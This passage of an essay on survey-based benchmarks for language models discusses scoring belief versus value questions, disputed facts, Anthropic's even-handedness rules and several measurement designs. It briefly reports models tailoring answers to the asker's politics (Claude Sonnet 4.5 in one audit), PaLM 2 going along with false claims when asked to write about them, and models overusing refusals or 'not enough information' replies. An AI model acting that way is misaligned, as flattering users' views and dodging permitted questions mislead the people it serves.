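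The best answer to the worry about power is that a researcher who uses a poll as the answer key has also chosen the survey's respondents as an authority. They are a sensible authority on what people value, but a review of the medical research is a better authority on whether vaccines cause autism. Calling the choice neutral doesn't remove the researcher's responsibility for it.

### Facts in dispute

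Factual questions on which experts or records disagree pose a stronger challenge to separation. Fane and Surdeanu (2026), in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, argue that a factual question can have several legitimate answers, depending on "whose sources and authorities one recognises". They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a volunteer-edited database that can store conflicting values for the same fact. They tested four language models on these claims, and none reliably acknowledged the disputes. Reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, did more harm than good.

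Fane and Surdeanu see a confident single answer to such a question as a failure of representation, like ignoring a minority's values. Their argument extends pluralism to questions of fact, but it doesn't justify copying popular mistakes, because the authorities in a dispute have reasons or records to support their answers, while the Canadians who named Geneva were mostly relying on a vague impression.

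People dispute facts for different reasons. Sometimes there is one true answer but the sources conflict, as with whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910, a question in the dataset for *Blind Men and the Elephant*. Sometimes the answer depends on whose claim one accepts. Britain governs the Falkland Islands and Argentina claims them, so the accurate reply to "Whose are they?" reports both facts. People may also use a word differently, as when they argue about whether Pluto is a planet. *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements* examines how often language models' apparent factual errors are really disagreements of this kind.

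Distributional pluralism handles all of these badly. A model that gave 26 August to half its users and 27 August to the rest would match the split between the sources, but no user would learn that the sources disagree. Averaging is no better. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026), a study of how accounts of historical events diverge, gives a hypothetical example in which one source reports 15,000 casualties and another reports 1,500. Neither supports the average, 8,250. The study recommends reporting the discrepancy, since the disagreement is itself a historical fact, but warns against "false balance" when one side's account is demonstrably pseudohistorical.

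Models seem to have difficulty reporting conflicting evidence accurately, even when the prompt contains it. *WikiContradict*, a 2024 benchmark, uses 253 real contradictions from Wikipedia. When researchers gave models two passages with contradictory facts, all the models struggled to reflect the conflict accurately in their answers.

A model's answer can also depend on the format of the question. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that models gave balanced answers when they wrote freely about questions without a consensus, but took sides when they had to act as judges. On scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice helps to prevent urinary tract infections, they tended to choose "no". A survey question with lettered options also forces a choice, so a model may put nearly all its probability on one letter even though it would describe the dispute if a user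 asked the same question in conversation.

A developer still needs a way to tell a dispute among sources from mere disagreement among the public. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), which proposes a way to store claims in databases, separates disagreements from personal opinions. In a disagreement, two claims can't both be correct, and later evidence may settle the matter. A personal opinion is an evaluation, which evidence isn't expected to settle. By this standard, the vaccine question was a disagreement that evidence has since settled, and it remains settled even though 10% still chose the wrong answer.

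### Anthropic's rules for Claude

In a November 2025 post on political even-handedness, Anthropic published rules that bear on most of these questions. Under these rules, Claude should stay factually accurate on any topic, avoid volunteering political opinions, and try to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus".

That rule separates settled questions from unsettled ones rather than facts from values. Claude should present several views on an unsettled empirical question, such as a disputed effect of immigration on wages, but need not do so on a settled moral question, such as whether slavery was wrong. For disputed facts, this is a better guide than simply dividing questions into facts and values, but it depends on whose consensus counts. If "empirical consensus" meant agreement among the general public, the location of the IMF would be an open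 question in Canada. The rule makes sense only if it means consensus among people who know the evidence, which brings back the problem of who decides.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its models, treats balance on controversial topics as a default. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, can switch it off for purposes such as debate practice. Anthropic explains that such instructions don't change the standard for judging Claude's behaviour, but they do change which behaviour best meets it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic uses the term "performative assertions" for what Claude says when it plays a character or argues a side on request. If Claude said that the IMF is in Geneva while simulating a survey respondent, that would presumably be a performative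 assertion, whereas the same reply to a sincere question would be an error.

These are statements of intent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the models whose answers shifted to suit the asker's politics in Törnberg and Schimmel's audit. Covering several views is also hard in practice. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2026) reports that models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1 on a measure of how well they represent the range of views.

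### What depends on the use of the score

Researchers can settle much of the argument between fidelity and separation by stating what the model is for. The table lists what each use seems to require on questions where the evidence or the values are reasonably clear.

| Use | Belief item with a firm answer | Value item |
|---|---|---|
| Trying out a questionnaire | Reproduce all the answers, including guesses | Reproduce all the answers |
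| Simulating how people will act | Reproduce the mistakes that people act on | Reproduce the preferences that people act on |
| Auditing default answers | Check accuracy, and don't count a correct answer as bias | Report which groups the model resembles |
| Answering a user's question | Give the correct answer | Describe the main views, unless the user asks for one |

A pollster may want a model to reproduce a group's mistaken answers, while a parent may want the same model to give correct ones, even if they agree about everything. Sorensen and colleagues similarly write that each of their kinds of pluralism suits a different domain and that a single model may not be able to satisfy all of them.

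People who want a model to answer users accurately can still disagree about what counts as a settled fact, and about whether a word like "safe" or "corrupt" has a checkable factual core. Specifying how the model will be used doesn't help with these disagreements, because they are about the question itself.

Mixed items raise a further problem when a model is supposed to speak for people, for example by telling a city council what residents want. Suppose 60% of residents support longer prison sentences, and half of these supporters do so only because they wrongly think violent crime has risen. A model that matches the poll reports 60% support, while one that keeps the residents' values but corrects the mistake reports 30%.

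A defender of representation would say that the residents gave their answer and nobody asked the model to improve on it. A defender of separation would reply that a policy based on the mistake won't give those residents what they want, just as the duel won't give both gentlemen a victory. Both have a point, but the 30% is itself a guess about what people would say if they knew the facts. Some might find new reasons for the same view, as people often do. The council could find out by showing a sample of residents the crime figures and then asking them again.

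## Ways to score belief items and value items separately

Scoring belief items and value items separately can reverse which of two models comes out ahead.

### A six-item example

Suppose researchers in an invented country ask two groups of people and two models whether they agree with six statements. The table gives the share of each group that agrees and the probability each model assigns to "agree". Official records show that both belief statements are false.

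| Statement | Type | Group 1 | Group 2 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of our electricity comes from coal | Belief | 60% | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| Fewer children finish school than 20 years ago | Belief | 50% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| Divorce is morally acceptable | Value | 70% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
| Freedom matters more than equality | Value | 40% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Obedience is an important quality in a child | Value | 80% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
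| Children leaving school early is a very big problem | Mixed | 60% | 40% | 20% | 50% |

For items with two options, OpinionQA's formula scores each item as 1 minus the absolute difference between the model's share and the group's. On the coal statement, for example, Model A scores $1 - |0 - 0.60| = 0.40$ for Group 1.

| Item | A, Group 1 | A, Group 2 | B, Group 1 | B, Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
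| Coal | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Finishing school | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Divorce | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Freedom | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Obedience | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Leaving school early | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Total | 4.20 | 4.80 | 4.80 | 5.00 |
| Pooled average (total ÷ 6) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Model B has the higher pooled average for both groups. Model A also seems to favour Group 2, by 0.10.

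Scoring by type means averaging the three value items alone. Model A gets $2.70 / 3 = 0.90$ for each group, while Model B gets $2.10 / 3 = 0.70$ for Group 1 and $2.30 / 3 = 0.77$ for Group 2. For the belief items, the score is the share of correct answers, regardless of group. Model A always rejects the false statements, while Model B rejects them 50% and 60% of the time, an average of 55%.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
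|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on belief items | 100% | 55% |
| Match on value items, Groups 1 and 2 | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.70 and 0.77 |
| Match on the mixed item, Groups 1 and 2 | 0.60 and 0.80 | 0.90 and 0.90 |

Model A is now ahead on both facts and values, and its apparent preference for Group 2 has disappeared from the value items. Model B still leads on the mixed item, but that result is hard to interpret because Model A's low figure might reflect either the records, which show that more children now finish school, or a different view of how much leaving school early matters.

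### Labelling the questions

The result depends on how the researcher labels the items. If the researcher counted the mixed item as a value item, Model A would still lead for Group 1, by 0.825 to 0.75. If the researcher also mistook the statement about finishing school for a value item, Model B would lead again, by 0.78 to 0.76. The researcher should therefore report how often independent labellers agree.

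Two people who choose labels at random will sometimes agree, so researchers often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two people agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The 40 GlobalOpinionQA questions were classified earlier as 15 belief, 16 mixed, 8 value and 1 self-report. If a second person reached the same totals but agreed on only 30 of the questions, $p_o$ would be 0.75, $p_e$ would be $(15^2 + 16^2 + 8^2 + 1^2)/40^2 = 0.34$, and kappa would be 0.62.

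Many people find it difficult to tell factual statements from opinions. For *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), Pew Research Center showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements, five opinions and two "borderline" statements. Respondents classified each one as factual, whether or not they thought it was accurate, or as an opinion, whether or not they agreed with it. For each set of five, a majority classified at least three statements correctly. Someone guessing would do that half the time, and Pew describes the result as only a little better than guessing.

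Party loyalty affected people's answers. Among Democrats, 89% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as a factual statement, compared with 63% of Republicans. And 37% of Democrats but 17% of Republicans classed the claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy" as factual. People who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it, so some may have used "opinion" to mean "false".

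Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, found that people asked to tell statements of fact from opinions gave more wrong answers than right ones. Some of the errors were random and some were partisan. People with more political sophistication did better, but the more polarised partisans were, the more they saw their own side as having facts and the other side as having opinions. A benchmark's developers should therefore train their labellers and recruit them from across the political spectrum, rather than use untrained crowd workers.

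Experts' labels can also be disputed. Pew Research Center developed its labels with subject-matter experts and an external advisory board, but its methodology gives no figure for how often they agreed. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Pew broke its own definitions. Pew classified as an opinion the statement that immigrants who are in the United States illegally are "a very big problem", although researchers use crime figures and economic models to argue about it. Pew also classified as factual the statement that ISIS lost "a significant portion" of its territory in 2017, although people can disagree about what is significant.

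The commentary is wrong to treat all five of Pew's opinions as claims of fact, since one is that abortion should be legal in most cases. But it is right that the statement about immigrants has a factual part, and a "mixed" label would address much of the criticism. This matters for benchmarks because the researchers adapted most of the opinion statements from existing opinion surveys, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A* about the study.

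Pew's borderline category includes the statement that additional scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism, because nobody knows what such a policy would do. By the definitions used here, that statement is a belief item with an uncertain answer, not a mixed item. Labellers should therefore make two separate judgements: whether a question concerns facts, values or both, and how firmly current evidence settles any factual part.

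### Keeping only value items

Another approach is to keep only the value items, which removes the need for an answer key. In the World Values Survey study that kept 144 questions, researchers did roughly this by removing questions with objective answers. Other researchers select questions by topic or by how much the answers vary, but these filters let belief items through.

In the preprint *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on 55 of the 353 World Values Survey questions in GlobalOpinionQA. Pourdavood favoured questions on which countries' average answers differ most, and sorted them into six domains: moral justifiability, gender and family, religion, tolerance, political authority and economic values. Across the 52 questions with usable answers, Claude's answers correlated most strongly with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28).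 The United States ranked 14th. On more than half of the questions, Claude's answer fell outside the range of the countries' answers.

Some of these questions ask about beliefs rather than values, including those about belief in God, corruption and whether elections are fair. Countries' answers about corruption differ partly because the amount of corruption differs, so choosing questions with large differences between countries can bring in belief items. Comparing Claude with country averages also makes it look more extreme than comparing it with individual people would. Claude gave the same answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer. A person who answered 10 on a ten-point scale would also fall outside the range of country averages, unless everyone in some country answered 10.

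Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice, such as one from a parent whose son has just said he is gay. Another copy of Claude judged which position on the survey scale the advice implied, and a human check of 40 replies gave a kappa of 0.93. Starting the request with "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries had no measurable effect on the positions. Pourdavood interprets this as a fixed set of cultural values. That is reasonable for a value question such as divorce, but the correct answer about whether elections are fair often depends on the country, so giving the same answer for every country could be a factual error.

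Other studies have used looser filters:

- *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* took 94 of the World Values Survey's 259 core questions from 11 categories, one of which is corruption.
- *ACE-Align* measures "cultural values" with 240 questions, 46 of them from categories about perceptions of security, migration, corruption, and science and technology.
- *Multilingual != Multicultural* kept questions with clear "for" and "against" positions, but people can also be for or against a false claim.

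A high score under any of the filters in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024), *ACE-Align* (2026) and *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) could still include shared mistakes, though the filters may suit those studies' purposes.

The Inglehart-Welzel map offers a more systematic selection. It uses a subset of World Values Survey questions to place societies on two axes, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) uses this subset. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) also limits its questions to the map's axes, after noting that some of the survey's questions concern people's experience more than their values. It reports that the two axes explain about 71% of the variation between societies. But the survival end of the second axis includes distrust, which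 is partly a belief about how other people behave.

Even a perfect filter would leave only eight of the 40 sampled questions, and the resulting score would not measure whether a model gets facts right.

### Checking beliefs against an authority

Researchers can score belief items against the answers of a stated authority instead of the population's. *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models* (Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues, 2023) uses professional fact-checkers as that authority. Its dataset, FactCheckQA, contains 20,871 claims from fact-checking articles, each with the publisher's verdict, country and date. It includes only publishers that had passed the International Fact-Checking Network's yearly review of non-partisanship and transparency.

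The prompt opens with the date and country, asks "Is it true that" followed by the claim, and requests a one-word answer. The date and country matter because the correct answer can depend on them. For example, the claim that both female prime ministers have been Conservatives was true in the United Kingdom in 2019 but not in 2023. The same opening would supply the country and year that many GlobalOpinionQA questions lack.

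Among the claims with a clear verdict, 12,515 were false and 1,710 were true, so a model that always said "No" would be right 88% of the time. Bashlovkina and colleagues therefore used *balanced accuracy*:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{true claims accepted}}{\text{all true claims}} + \frac{\text{false claims rejected}}{\text{all false claims}}\right)$$

A model that always says "No" scores 0.5. The researchers tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, a model from 2023.

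| Model size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XXS | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| S | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| L | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The wording of the request made a large difference. When the user said they had seen a claim somewhere and asked whether it was likely to be true, the S model rejected 44% of the true claims. When the user stated a false claim and asked for a short article about it, the model disagreed with the claim only 10% of the time. A model that answers survey-style questions accurately may therefore still respond inaccurately to other requests.

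This method rewards a model for matching a popular mistake only if the authority makes the same mistake. Bashlovkina and colleagues acknowledge that trusted publishers make mistakes, and say that a consensus among publishers would be a better standard than certification by one organisation. Fact-checkers also choose claims that make people wonder whether they are true, so their verdicts won't cover many survey questions. An answer key for a survey would need other authorities, such as a national statistics office for income inequality.

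Even among the claims the fact-checkers reviewed, 32% couldn't be rated simply true or false. Some mixed true and false statements, while others were out of date or misleading without being false. A survey's answer key should allow for items with no firm answer, and the benchmark should report how many of them it leaves out.

### Predicting what a group believes

Researchers can instead ask the model to predict the group's answers, as in SimBench and the work of Meister and colleagues. This method works for all four kinds of question.

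For belief items, a benchmark could report both accuracy on the direct question and error in predicting the group's answers. On the IMF question, a model that answers "Washington" and predicts that 37% of Canadians will say "Geneva" would do well on both.

Prediction scores still depend on how researchers collect and compare answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, compared models with World Values Survey respondents in five countries and three languages. Asking models to reason before answering, or sampling several answers instead of taking the most likely one, significantly changed how closely their answers matched people's. Two common measures of similarity also agreed only weakly. Libovický recommends reasoning prompts and dozens of samples per question, but the consumer-choice study described earlier found that reasoning made models'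 answer distributions less like people's. Researchers should therefore test more than one method before ranking models.

### Changing the wording or the options

A belief item has a clearer answer when its wording includes "according to" and a source, as in the survey experiment on evolution. For example, a benchmark could use the question "According to climate scientists, is human activity warming the planet?" This would test whether a model can report the scientific view, and it would leave less room for a political reading of the question.

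Adding a phrase such as "according to economists" changes the question. Researchers should also ask the plain version, since most users won't name a source. To compare the model with people, they would need to poll people with the new wording too. The method works only where the source has a reasonably clear position, so this phrase would not settle a question on which economists disagree.

A benchmark can also keep "don't know" and report three shares for each belief item: correct, wrong and "don't know". For a model's own answers, a scoring rule can make "don't know" worthwhile when the model is unsure. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $k$ points. If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, giving it earns on average

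$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if $p > k/(1+k)$. With $k = 1$, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with $k = 3$, when it is more than 75% likely. The choice of $k$ is a judgement about how harmful a wrong answer is.

Refusals should be counted separately, because a model may decline to give an opinion even when it has enough information. In Pourdavood's direct survey, 15% of Claude's replies were refusals, and three of the 55 questions produced no usable answer. VAL-Bench separates refusals from replies that say there isn't enough information. Claude Sonnet 4 said there wasn't enough information 23.5% of the time, compared with 0.08% for GPT-5's chat model. Gupta and colleagues set no ideal rate for such replies, because a model can overuse them to avoid answering, but may make things up if it uses them too little.

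### Consistency without a population

VAL-Bench needs no population target, because it scores only consistency. A second model reads the replies to each pair of opposing prompts and rates their agreement from −2 to 2. A pair gets 0 if the tested model refuses one prompt and 2 if it refuses both. The score is $25(\bar{s} + 2)$, where $\bar{s}$ is the average rating, so it runs from 0 to 100.

A model that refused everything would therefore score 100. But refusals explain little of Claude's lead over OpenAI's models. Claude Haiku 3.5, which had the highest score (68.8), refused one prompt in 30% of the pairs and both in 15%. Excluding all those pairs would raise its score to about 71.

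Gupta and colleagues used a model to filter Wikipedia's controversies and told it to look for disputes over values, priorities, interpretations or interests, "not just factual errors". Some largely factual disputes remain, including whether a particle accelerator could create a dangerous black hole and how effective the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals were.

If a model gives contradictory answers to a belief item, at least one must be wrong, but consistent answers could both be wrong. On a value item, consistency shows that the model has a stable position, but not which people share it or whether it is desirable. A consistency test is therefore useful alongside an accuracy score and a comparison with people, but can't replace either.

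### The difficulty with mixed items

Mixed items cause trouble for nearly every design, and some of the designs have had much more testing than others.

| Design | Testing so far | Difficulty with mixed items |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores by type | A proposal for opinion-survey benchmarks | They need their own score, with no obvious target |
| Value items only | Several studies, mostly with imperfect filters | A strict filter removes many political questions |
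| Accuracy against an authority | PaLM 2 on fact-checked claims | An answer key can't cover the value part |
| Predicting a group | Several studies of survey answers | A good prediction doesn't reveal the reasons for an answer |
| "According to" wording | Experiments on survey respondents | A source may settle the factual part but not the value part |
| Counting "don't know" | Surveys, and a similar count in VAL-Bench | The reply may mean a missing fact or an undecided value |
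| Consistency of stance | VAL-Bench, on more than 20 models | A stable position may rest on a false belief |

One possible solution is to use the answers of people who got the relevant fact right. In the six-item example, half of Group 1 wrongly believed that fewer children finish school. Suppose that 90% of those people called early leaving a very big problem, compared with 30% of the people who had the fact right. Together they produce the group's 60%:

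$$0.5 \times 0.90 + 0.5 \times 0.30 = 0.60$$

If the benchmark compared the models with the better-informed half, the target would be 30%. Model A, at 20%, would score 0.90 instead of 0.60, and Model B, at 50%, would score 0.80 instead of 0.90. The ranking on the mixed item would reverse too.

This proposal would need testing before it could be used as a correction. People who know a fact may also differ from those who don't in education, age or values, so an experiment that gives the fact to a random half of the respondents would provide a better target.

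Libovický's "self-correlation distance" could serve as another check, since it measures whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. In Group 1, a model could match the totals for both school questions but fail to reproduce the strong link between them. Both methods require each respondent's answers to several questions. The World Values Survey publishes these, but GlobalOpinionQA includes only the percentages for each country.
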